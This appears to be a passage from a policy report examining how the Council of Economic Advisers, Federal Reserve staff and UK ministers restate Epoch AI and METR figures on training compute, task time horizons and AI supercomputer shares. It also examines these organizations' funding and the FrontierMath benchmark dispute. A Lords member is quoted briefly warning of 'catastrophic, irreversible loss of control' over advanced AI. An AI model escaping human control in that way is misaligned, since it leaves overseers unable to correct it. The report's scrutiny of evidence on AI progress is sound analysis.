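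Official documents also reuse one another's figures. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) takes its comparison of American and European investment from a Federal Reserve note of October 2025. Epoch AI lists that note among the publications that refer to its work.

The Council, which advises the US president from within the White House, argues in its report that the United States leads the world in AI investment, performance and adoption. It credits Epoch AI as a source for 8 of the report's 14 charts and METR for a ninth. Few official documents rely so visibly on these two organizations, so the report is a good test of how such documents restate their figures.

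### Training compute, model counts and prices

The Council of Economic Advisers writes that the computing power used to train an AI model has grown "about 4-fold per year" since 2010. It cites Epoch AI's 2024 analysis, which found that the computing power used to train notable models grew by a factor of 4.1 a year over that period, with a 90% interval of 3.7 to 4.6. The Council reports the number and the starting year correctly. Omitting the interval does little harm because it is narrow, but the Council also omits the word "notable", so readers may think the rate applies to AI models in general.

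The Council's use of the figure is more questionable. Its chapter on metrics opens with the figure as the first evidence for the "speed of progress and change" in AI. But training compute is an input, and a new model can improve on its predecessor with less of it, as GPT-5 did. Later in the chapter, the Council more appropriately classifies training compute under investment.

The Council then writes that training compute has increased more than a billionfold since 2012. Fourfold annual growth over the 13 years to 2025 would produce only about a 67-millionfold increase, while a billionfold increase requires growth of 4.9 times a year. Both statements can be true, because the fourfold rate describes the trend across notable models, while the billionfold figure seems to come from comparing a model from 2012 with Grok 4, the largest of 2025. The Council doesn't explain the difference, so a reader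 who checks the arithmetic could easily conclude that one of the numbers is wrong.

Rounding a growth rate can also make a large difference over several years. The Council correctly reports that the hardware and energy costs of training a model grew 2.4 times a year from 2016 to 2024, but in the next sentence it rounds this to "almost a decade of annually doubling costs". Over eight years, annual doubling multiplies costs by 256, while growth of 2.4 times a year multiplies them by about 1,100.

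In its comparison of countries, the Council counts 154 American AI systems "of size about equal to GPT-3" out of 331 worldwide. These numbers come from Epoch AI's database, through Our World in Data. According to the note under the Council's chart, they cover every system trained with more than 10²³ FLOP. GPT-3 took about three times that amount and Grok 4 about 5,000 times, so the Council presents a minimum as a typical size. Readers may imagine 331 systems similar to a model from 2020, when the list includes the most powerful models in the world.

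The Council's sentence on prices has a similar problem. Under a heading about the cost per token, it writes that prices are falling "at least 9x per year, up to 900x per year", depending on the model. Epoch AI's range measures only how fast the price of reaching a *fixed* score on a test is falling. That estimate can hold even if a company charges as much for its newest model as it did for the last one, because an older or smaller model now reaches last year's score for less. An agency that always buys the best model and budgets for a ninefold price cut could therefore run short of money.

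### Task length and working "on its own"

For task length, the Council relies on METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the March 2025 post that introduced the time horizon. The Council's passage follows METR's closely and repeats its caveat that the best agents could not carry out substantive projects by themselves or reliably do even fairly low-skill computer work, such as that of a remote executive assistant. The Council deserves credit for including this important caveat, since the rest of its report is about how fast AI is advancing and how well America is doing.

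METR describes agents as "unable to reliably handle" such work, which the Council changes slightly to "unable to fully substitute" for the person who does it. The Council's wording allows for more capable agents, since software that dependably did nine tenths of an assistant's job would fit its description but not METR's.

The caveat was also ten months old when the Council repeated it with the word "currently". METR was describing models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a time horizon of about an hour. The Council's chart on the next page goes up to Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of nearly five hours. The caveat was probably still correct, since the best agents could complete very few of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index when the index came out. But the Council cites no newer evidence for it.

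The Council gives the trend as "doubling every 7 months for the past 6 years". METR had written "around 7 months" and was fairly confident only that there were between one and four doublings a year, a range the Council leaves out. Over three years, one doubling a year gives 8-fold growth, and four a year give about 4,100-fold.

A more serious omission is the success rate. The Council's text describes these as tasks that AI can "successfully complete", without giving a percentage or mentioning software. Only the chart's title specifies software engineering tasks and a 50% success rate. METR's post reported that models of early 2025 succeeded almost every time on tasks that take people less than 4 minutes, but less than 10% of the time on tasks of more than about 4 hours. METR concluded that the models could reliably complete only tasks of up to a few minutes, which a reader could not tell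 from the Council's text alone.

The Council infers from the doubling time that AI is getting better at managing "larger and larger projects on its own". This goes beyond the data, because the horizon measures how much human work a model can replace, not how long it can work unsupervised. METR's own wording made the inference easy, however. METR predicted in its post that agents would "independently complete" software tasks that take people days or weeks, and that AI would carry out month-long projects "autonomously" by the end of the decade. These were forecasts that depended on the trend continuing, whereas the Council describes a change already under way.

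Not every omission makes AI look more impressive. METR also reported that if it used only data from 2024 and 2025, the forecast date for month-long tasks came about two and a half years earlier. The Council mentions only the slower, long-run rate. It also leaves out what may be the most useful sentence in the post for a policymaker, which is that even a tenfold error in the measured horizons would move the forecasts by only about two years. (Tenfold growth takes 3.3 doublings, or 23 months at seven months each.)

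The Council's chart has a linear scale from 0 to 6 hours. As in the experiments with epidemic charts, readers can see how much the horizon grew in the last year but can hardly distinguish the horizons of models released before 2024 from zero. The doubling time in the text helps correct the impression that progress began suddenly.

### The jump on SWE-bench

The Council writes that AI performance on SWE-bench "jumped from 4 percent to 72 percent" between 2023 and 2024. It credits the AI Index, which had already summarized the scores. The Council doesn't name the benchmark version, the harness or the models that achieved them.

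The document defines saturation as near-perfect scores on older benchmarks, then presents the jump as an example. A score of 72% doesn't fit that definition, although the benchmark's faulty tests left the models less than 28 percentage points of room to improve.

The Council's choice of years matters more. By the time its report came out, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, the version that companies usually report, was about 81%. Assuming that the Council's 72% refers to the same version, AI had gained 68 percentage points in one year and only about 9 in the next. The score had become a poor measure of progress, so either gain alone could mislead an official into thinking that coding ability was still rising at the earlier speed or that it had stalled.

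### Three quarters of a sample

The Council states that, as of May 2025, the United States had "about 74 percent of the world's compute capacity for AI". This figure comes from a dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers, or GPU clusters, which are large groups of AI chips that work together. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, the paper that introduced the dataset, put the March 2025 shares at around 75% for the United States and around 15% for China. But the paper estimates that the dataset covers only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance.

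The caveat about coverage became less prominent as the figures were restated. The paper has a separate section on coverage and repeats its estimate of 10 to 20% beneath its charts of countries. The Epoch AI web page that the Council cites begins by stating that the United States contains about three quarters of "global GPU cluster performance", without mentioning coverage. The Council then extended the claim from GPU cluster performance to all computing capacity for AI. It gives the coverage estimate only in the note under its chart.

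This small dataset contains the systems that researchers could find out about, so it lacks the random selection that lets a small opinion poll represent a whole population. It includes about half of Meta's computing power and none of Apple's. It probably covers government systems much better than company ones, because governments publish more about their projects.

In the dataset, which has uneven coverage, the United States has three times as much computing power as the rest of the world combined.

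| Coverage of US systems compared with others | True US share |
|---|---|
| Half as good | 86% |
| Equal | 75% |
| Twice as good | 60% |
| Three times as good | 50% |

The claim that the United States has a majority is therefore fairly safe, since it would be wrong only if the dataset covered American systems more than three times as well as others. The 74% figure is much less certain. Pilz and his co-authors believe the distribution is "broadly representative" and say they checked the country shares against other data, but they warn that adding one system can change the distribution significantly. For instance, xAI's Colossus made up more than a fifth of the American total in March 2025, and without it the American share would have been about 70%.

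China's share in the dataset rose from about 20% at the start of 2019 to about 40% at the start of 2022, then fell to 15%. The researchers don't know whether the doubling really happened or only reflects which systems they found, so officials shouldn't attach any meaning to a change of a few points.

The choice of unit also affects the measured American lead over China. The American systems have about five times the performance of the Chinese ones in calculations on 16-bit numbers, the measure used in the Council's chart. The lead grows to nearly eight times in H100 equivalents, which give more weight to newer chips that can also work with 8-bit numbers.

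Even an accurate share would show only where the supercomputers are. According to the paper, location doesn't determine who owns a supercomputer or who can use it, since some have owners based in another country and customers can rent many of them over the internet. The Council's use of "has" obscures the difference between hosting supercomputers and owning or using them. Epoch AI's list of planned projects includes a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, with more than 16 times the power capacity of Colossus. G42, an Emirati company, will build the campus and run it with several American companies. Its chips would count towards the United Arab Emirates' share even if American companies were their main users.

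The Council also puts the 74% in its section on adoption and usage, though the number of chips in a country is a poor measure of how much its people use AI. The next page of its report, for example, attributes only 19% of ChatGPT traffic to the United States.

Later readers will find it hard to update the figure because Epoch AI has since marked the dataset as deprecated and sends readers to its newer database of large data centers. Outsiders also can't easily check the Chinese entries, because Epoch AI conceals the names of Chinese systems and rounds their values in the published data, according to its *GPU Clusters Documentation*. More recent evidence points in the same direction. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an estimate that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. But China also uses Nvidia chips, including smuggled ones, so Huawei's output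 doesn't measure China's share.

The Council had no official count to use instead. Companies own most of the large systems, and Pilz and his co-authors point out that governments increasingly lack data on the AI infrastructure in their own countries. They suggest that governments could require companies to report the performance of their largest supercomputers and the total size of their infrastructure. These reports would help an official who needs to know the American share to within a few percentage points far more than better wording would.

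### The Federal Reserve's version of METR's chart

Six months after the Council's report, Federal Reserve staff used METR's data with more care. Their note dated July 17, 2026, *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), proposes public indicators for tracking how AI affects the economy. The first chart is METR's. Its title specifies software engineering tasks and a 50% success rate, and the text beneath it explains that the horizon comes from a fitted curve. The main text adds that METR's tasks come from software engineering and machine learning, and that it remains to be seen whether the trend will extend to other work.

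Soto and colleagues also distinguish between what is technically feasible, which the time horizon shows, and what is cost-effective. The Council's report omits this distinction, but employers will use AI only if it is both. A company has to pay once to connect an agent to its own systems, which can be expensive and is hard for outsiders to measure, and then pay for computation each time the agent works. Soto and colleagues do not publish raw comparisons of token prices because they consider them misleading, since better models may cost more per token but need fewer tokens for a task.

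The Federal Reserve's *The AI Buildout and the Economy* charts METR's time-horizon estimates without their confidence intervals. A note discloses the omission, which is more honest than leaving the intervals out silently, but readers still can't tell how wide they are. The accessible version of the chart lists a horizon of 11.98 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and 5.7 hours for GPT-5.4, released a month later. These figures are weak evidence that OpenAI's model was only half as capable, because METR's interval for Opus 4.6 starts at 5 hours, below the estimate for GPT-5.4. The value "11.98" also suggests a precision that METR never claimed.

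GPT-5.4 is the last model on the note's chart. Two months before the note came out, METR had added Claude Mythos Preview to its own chart, with the warning about measurements above 16 hours. Soto and colleagues may have had a good reason to leave out a model whose horizon METR could not measure properly. But they recommend the time horizon as an indicator researchers can keep tracking, and they don't mention that METR's tasks had become too short for the best models. Anyone who followed the recommendation would have found this out at the next update.

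The Federal Reserve's table uses METR's March correction, giving Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4.88 hours (about 4 hours 53 minutes) instead of the 5 hours 20 minutes METR published in January. The table rounds every horizon to a hundredth of an hour, or 36 seconds, so GPT-2 and GPT-3 appear with horizons of zero. It therefore can't be used to calculate METR's growth rate for horizons since 2019.

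Soto and colleagues describe that rate loosely. They write that "as of mid 2026" the horizon has been doubling "roughly every several months", and they cite a 2025 paper by Kwa and colleagues. The newest model in that paper is o3, so the paper can't support a statement about 2026. The Federal Reserve's own table would have been a better source. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the horizon grew about 170-fold, which means it doubled every 4.7 months.

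The note's forecast is also vague. It predicts that AI could handle a full workweek of tasks "within years" if the pace continues. Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of 12 hours, so a 40-hour horizon is less than two doublings away. Even at the slow rate of one doubling every seven months, a model would reach it in early 2027, about seven months after the note came out. "Within years" is not wrong, but a reader could take it to mean 2029 or 2030, which is much later than the trend implies.

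### A ministerial statement without a number

In the British House of Lords, a minister cited a finding about AI progress without giving the figure. On January 26, 2026, members questioned Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a junior technology minister, about the government's plans for superintelligent AI. One asked about its risks to the economy and the labor market. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, the minister replied that the AI Security Institute had found "a sharp rise in AI capabilities" over the previous 18 months and considered further growth "almost certain".

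The minister's answer contains no number, unit or field of work. If "capabilities" meant METR's time horizon, 18 months of growth would be about 6-fold at the original doubling time of 207 days and about 70-fold at the fastest recent one of 89 days. Either could count as a sharp rise. She also didn't explain what the rise meant for jobs, which the questioner wanted to know.

Later revisions can't make a vague statement wrong, but its vagueness also makes it useless for planning. A member could not have used the minister's statement to argue for or against faster retraining of workers. The only precise part is "almost certain", which describes confidence in a trend whose size the minister never gave.

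Earlier in the debate, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath had quoted the Institute's warning of a "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control" over advanced AI. He kept the Institute's qualification that this was a worst case but left out what might cause the loss of control. As with the minister's restatement, a listener would have to find the Institute's report to learn what he was referring to.

### Wording side by side

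| Source wording | Official wording | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI: 4.1 times a year for notable models since 2010 | Council: "about 4-fold per year" since 2010 | Correct number, but no interval and no mention of "notable" models |
| Epoch AI: systems trained with more than 10²³ FLOP | Council: "about equal to GPT-3" | A minimum became a typical size |
| METR: agents "unable to reliably handle" remote assistance | Council: "unable to fully substitute" for an assistant | Caveat kept but softened, and ten months old |
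| METR: "around 7 months" at 50% success | Council: "doubling every 7 months" | Success rate only in the chart title, and "on its own" added |
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers*: around 75% of a dataset with 10 to 20% coverage | Council: "about 74 percent of the world's compute capacity" | A sample became the world, with coverage only in a chart note |
| METR: 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5 to 66 | Federal Reserve: 11.98 hours | Interval omitted, as the chart's note states |

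The Council and the Federal Reserve copied most of the numbers correctly. The main losses were details about what was counted, how often the AI succeeded and how much of the world the data cover. Several of those details appear only in the official documents' chart titles and notes, so a legislator's aide who copies a sentence from the main text into a speech will omit them.

### Whether any decision rests on the figures

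None of these documents connects a particular decision to a particular figure. The Council's report ends with a list of the Trump administration's AI policies, including tax breaks for data center equipment, the AI Action Plan and an order to speed up permits. All three date from July 2025, six months before the report, so its figures support choices the administration had already made. The officials who wrote those policies may have seen earlier versions of the same data, but the Council presents no evidence that they did.

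Soto and colleagues recommend indicators to watch and propose no change in policy. They conclude that the economy is still building up its AI infrastructure and that AI has not yet displaced workers broadly. They base this mostly on investment, productivity and employment data, so their conclusion would be much the same without METR's chart.

In the House of Lords, Lord Clement-Jones pointed out that the government had not even published a consultation 18 months after promising binding regulation of the most powerful models. The minister declined to speculate about future legislation. A "sharp rise" in capabilities had not yet led to a bill, though it may have had some effect inside the ministry.

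The figures may have had more influence through briefings and paid consultations, where officials can ask about the decision they have to make. Epoch AI names the UK AI Security Institute and the EU AI Office as clients, but its impact report doesn't describe what Epoch AI told them or what they did next.

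## Funding, access and correction of errors

Officials quote Epoch AI, METR, RAND and CSET partly because no AI company owns or runs them. But Epoch AI does paid work for AI developers, METR depends on developers for access to unreleased models, RAND gets most of its money from the US government, and CSET began with a grant from one philanthropic funder.

### Who pays

Epoch AI lists every donation of $70,000 or more. Its largest donor is Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, which has given it about $47.8 million since June 2022. The other donations with a stated amount add up to $2.2 million, so Coefficient Giving accounts for about 96% of the stated total. Its latest grant, $22.7 million in October 2026, is more than four times what Epoch AI spent in all of 2025.

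Epoch AI also sells its services. Its clients have included OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, as well as the EU AI Office, Britain's technology ministry and the investment firm Bridgewater. Epoch AI's *Work with our experts* offers access on retainer, with answers within 24 hours. Before taking on a project, Epoch AI asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it can publish. But it doesn't disclose what clients pay, so outsiders can't tell how much of its income comes from AI companies.

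Epoch AI holds semiconductor and AI stocks as part of a diversified portfolio. It reasons that gains on these stocks would give it more money in the scenarios where its work matters most. The holdings also give it a small financial interest in optimism about AI, which its findings can encourage.

METR relies mainly on donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Its supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), Schmidt Sciences and the AI Security Institute. A contract with the European AI Office provides a small part of its income. METR names these funders but does not say how much each gave.

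Refusing the companies' money makes hiring harder. Barnes explains in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR has to compete with the leading AI companies for staff. METR does accept free use of the companies' models. This is probably worth a lot, since six attempts at each of 228 tasks come to 1,368 runs per model, some of them many hours long.

RAND's *How We're Funded* reports revenue of $469.7 million for fiscal year 2025, excluding subcontracts and RAND-initiated research. US federal agencies provided about 71% of this. (The 92% mentioned earlier is the federal share of US contracts and grants alone.) Foundations and other contributors provided 19%, and private companies less than 1%. RAND is therefore largely independent of the AI industry but not of the government it advises. It says its research is free of commercial, partisan and ideological bias regardless of the sponsor.

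Some of RAND's work on emerging technology began with philanthropic money. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records a gift of $10.5 million in October 2023, which RAND's president, Jason Matheny, could spend at his discretion. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)* records another $2.5 million, which Matheny assigned to technology policy training and research for policymakers.

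CSET is the organization that most clearly depends on one funder. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* lists a founding grant of $55 million over five years, awarded in January 2019, and two grants from 2021 of $8 million and $38.9 million. The three grants total $101.9 million, which fits CSET's statement that its main funder had raised its support to more than $100 million for 2019 to 2025.

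CSET's *Funding Policy* lists Open Philanthropy in the "$10,000,000+" band, so a reader could underestimate the total tenfold. Google's charitable arm and the Musk Foundation are in the band from $1 million to just under $10 million. The bands have no dates, so they don't show who is paying for CSET's current work. CSET staff declare their interests in a register that CSET reviews regularly, but the register is internal.

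| Organization | Largest source of money | Money from AI developers | What it discloses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Coefficient Giving | Yes, for commissioned work | Exact donations, but not what clients pay |
| METR | Donations | None, but free use of models | Funders' names |
| RAND | US federal agencies | Under 1% from private companies of all kinds | Totals by type of funder, and names above $100,000 |
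| CSET | Open Philanthropy | A gift from Google's charitable arm | Names in broad bands |

### What METR needs from the companies

METR's *Featured Research* lists 22 evaluations, reviews and investigations, 19 of them marked as partnerships with a company. The other three cover models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. METR can test a public model without its developer's help, but it needs the company's agreement to examine an unreleased model or find out how the company uses AI internally.

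The companies' terms have improved. In 2024, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* warned against treating METR's early work as audits. METR described its tests as informal pilots and had no formal access commitments. Some later agreements required METR to submit its evaluation reports to the company for approval.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models but had no right to approve the public report. They could redact their own non-public information, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the redaction highly relevant to the conclusions. Any company could have left partway through without METR telling the public.

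METR says openly that its need for good relations with the companies affected the report. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, and its candor is a reason to take them seriously. But a report written under these terms would be little help to a regulator who wants to know which company has the weakest safeguards.

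Confidentiality also limits what METR can tell officials in private. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. Companies would probably not grant access without such rules, but the rules mean that METR may know about a sharp rise in capabilities before it can warn anyone.

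### The FrontierMath dispute

Epoch AI's worst conflict of interest so far involved FrontierMath, its best-known benchmark. OpenAI commissioned Epoch AI to produce the 300 advanced mathematics problems that became the benchmark's core, but Epoch AI didn't mention OpenAI when it announced FrontierMath in November 2024. On December 20, OpenAI introduced its o3 model and reported that it had solved 25.2% of the problems; the previous best was 2.0% (The Decoder, *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*). Epoch AI updated its paper the same day to thank OpenAI for its support.

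More than 60 mathematicians helped write the FrontierMath problems. According to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, the LessWrong post that started the dispute, many of them didn't know of OpenAI's involvement, even after the o3 announcement. They had signed nondisclosure agreements, and Epoch AI had told them not to discuss the problems by email. Most apparently believed that only Epoch AI would have the questions and answers, but OpenAI owned the problems and had most of the solutions.

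Epoch AI's Tamay Besiroglu apologized in a reply to the post. He wrote that the contract had barred Epoch AI from disclosing who funded the benchmark until around the launch of o3, and that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. Epoch AI had told some of the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, but not which one. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later stated that Epoch AI needed permission to name OpenAI, but that nothing had prevented it from telling every contributor that an AI company was the sponsor.

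Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems. One commenter on the post asked how anyone could check that OpenAI had kept the agreement. Others pointed out that OpenAI could benefit without training on the problems, by testing many experimental models on them and keeping whichever design scored best, while its competitors had no such access. OpenAI staff denied having used FrontierMath to guide the development of o3.

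The best protection against both kinds of misuse is a set of problems that the developer can't solve in advance. Besiroglu replied as if such a set already existed, but Epoch AI's lead mathematician wrote around the same time that Epoch was still developing it. He personally believed OpenAI's score, but said that Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own test. So when OpenAI announced the record, nobody outside the company had verified it.

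Epoch AI settled on a set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. A set of that size can reveal gross cheating but not a small advantage. If a model solves about a quarter of the 50 problems, the 95% interval runs from roughly 15% to 39%. A model that scored 25% on problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 5% on the 50 others would look very suspicious, but a difference between 25% and 18% could easily be due to chance.

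Epoch AI promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to publish the same information. The available evidence suggests it has kept this promise. It publicly says that OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath Tier 4, and its funding page lists its projects for AI companies. It also withholds 20 of Tier 4's 50 problems, a larger share than in the earlier problem set, though 20 problems allow an even rougher check than the 50 withheld from that set.

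OpenAI still owns the original 300 FrontierMath problems, and Epoch AI needs its written permission to share them. This restriction helps keep the answers out of training data, but it also prevents outside mathematicians from finding mistakes. The benchmark had been in use for well over a year before Epoch AI published a corrected version in June 2026. Epoch AI lists a 2026 audit of the benchmark's data among its projects with OpenAI, so the company with the most to gain from a high score was also involved in checking the test.

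### One funder behind several organizations

Some critics object that a single philanthropic network pays for much of the evidence on AI progress and thereby shapes what researchers measure. Funding disclosures support the first claim. Coefficient Giving is the main donor to Epoch AI, was the main funder of CSET through 2025, and has supported RAND.

The same people also appear repeatedly across these grants and organizations. Luke Muehlhauser investigated the founding grant to CSET for Open Philanthropy and later recommended the 2024 gift to RAND. Matheny was CSET's first director before he became president of RAND. Helen Toner, whose workshop report on automated AI research was discussed earlier, worked at Open Philanthropy before she helped found CSET.

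The criticism applies less to METR, which doesn't list Coefficient Giving as a funder, although its list is incomplete. But METR paid Epoch AI to help develop a software benchmark, and Ajeya Cotra, a member of METR's technical staff, was on Epoch AI's board in January 2026. Officials should therefore not treat agreement between the two organizations as confirmation from unconnected groups.

The organizations mostly reply with general statements about independence. Epoch AI points to its editorial control and says its staff are divided over whether AI progress will be good for the world. CSET says experts shape its research agenda and its funding frees researchers from short-term deliverables. METR argues independent funding lets it pursue the most promising research. None of these replies addresses how a funder influences the field by choosing which organizations to support.

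Open Philanthropy was unusually open about its reasons for funding CSET. It thought that national security officials often paid too much attention to technological superiority and too little to accidents, and it valued Matheny partly because he shared its concern about risks from new technology. It also worried that drawing officials' attention to AI could lead to premature regulation. A funder that selects people with similar concerns has little need to interfere later, so a rule about editorial independence can't prevent this kind of influence.

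Funding probably affects what researchers choose to study more than the numbers they report. Anyone can recalculate the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B from Meta's disclosures, whoever funds Epoch AI. But researchers have measured autonomous software work, which matters for AI research and loss of control, far more thoroughly than the routine office work that concerns most ministries. METR's mission explains much of that emphasis, and a donor with other priorities might have paid for different tests.

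Coefficient Giving also has a reason to want accurate figures, because errors could lead it to misspend its own money. In a testimonial for Epoch AI's 2025 impact report, Muehlhauser writes that Epoch AI's reports have often supplied estimates for the forecasts behind his organization's AI grants.

In the same report, Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI says that, from what she has heard, Epoch AI is "highly trusted by all camps", at least in federal policy circles in Washington. Epoch AI had asked people who benefit from its work how it had helped them, and published some of the answers. Of the ten testimonials, one comes from its main donor, one from its client Google DeepMind, and none from a serving official. The Council of Economic Advisers' heavy use of Epoch AI's data is better evidence of official trust, though the Council may have had no other source.

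### How corrections reach readers

Epoch AI lets anyone download its databases, and ErnestScribbler and Fithian have used METR's published results to recalculate its time horizons. METR has also released Hawk, its software for running evaluations. But both organizations keep most of their test questions private, so outsiders can repeat the analysis but not the whole test.

| Organization | Example of a changed figure or dataset | How a reader could find out |
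|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | FrontierMath problems | A new version of the benchmark |
| Epoch AI | Data on GPU clusters | A "deprecated" label on the dataset |
| METR | Time horizons of recent models | A research note and new values in the data |
| RAND | Power demand in 2030 | Comparison with later forecasts |
| CSET | Growth of training compute | Comparison with Epoch AI's current rate |

The first three changes came from the organizations themselves. RAND and CSET mostly publish dated papers, so readers usually have to look for newer data to learn whether an old projection has held up.

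METR's correction of March 2026 was public, but officials could easily miss it because the title of the note it appeared in refers to the impact of modelling assumptions, not to changes in published values. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), written for its supporters, lists the note under the same description and doesn't mention a correction.

The Federal Reserve used the corrected values because its staff drew on METR's data after March. The Council of Economic Advisers published its report in January, before the corrected values were available. This happened to make little difference, because the older estimate the Council charted for Claude Opus 4.5 is only four minutes below the corrected one.

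The Council's 74% figure for the American share of AI computing capacity is more troublesome. Epoch AI's website labels the dataset behind it "deprecated", but a reader of the Council's report won't see that label. A legislator's aide could copy the figure years from now without learning that its source is out of date.

Research organizations can't follow every copy of their figures, but they could warn the most prominent users when an important figure changes. Epoch AI counted 107 notable mentions in media and reports in 2025, so it already tracks some of the documents that cite it and could write to their publishers. Government authors could help by stating which version of the data they used and when they downloaded it, so that later readers would at least know what to check.
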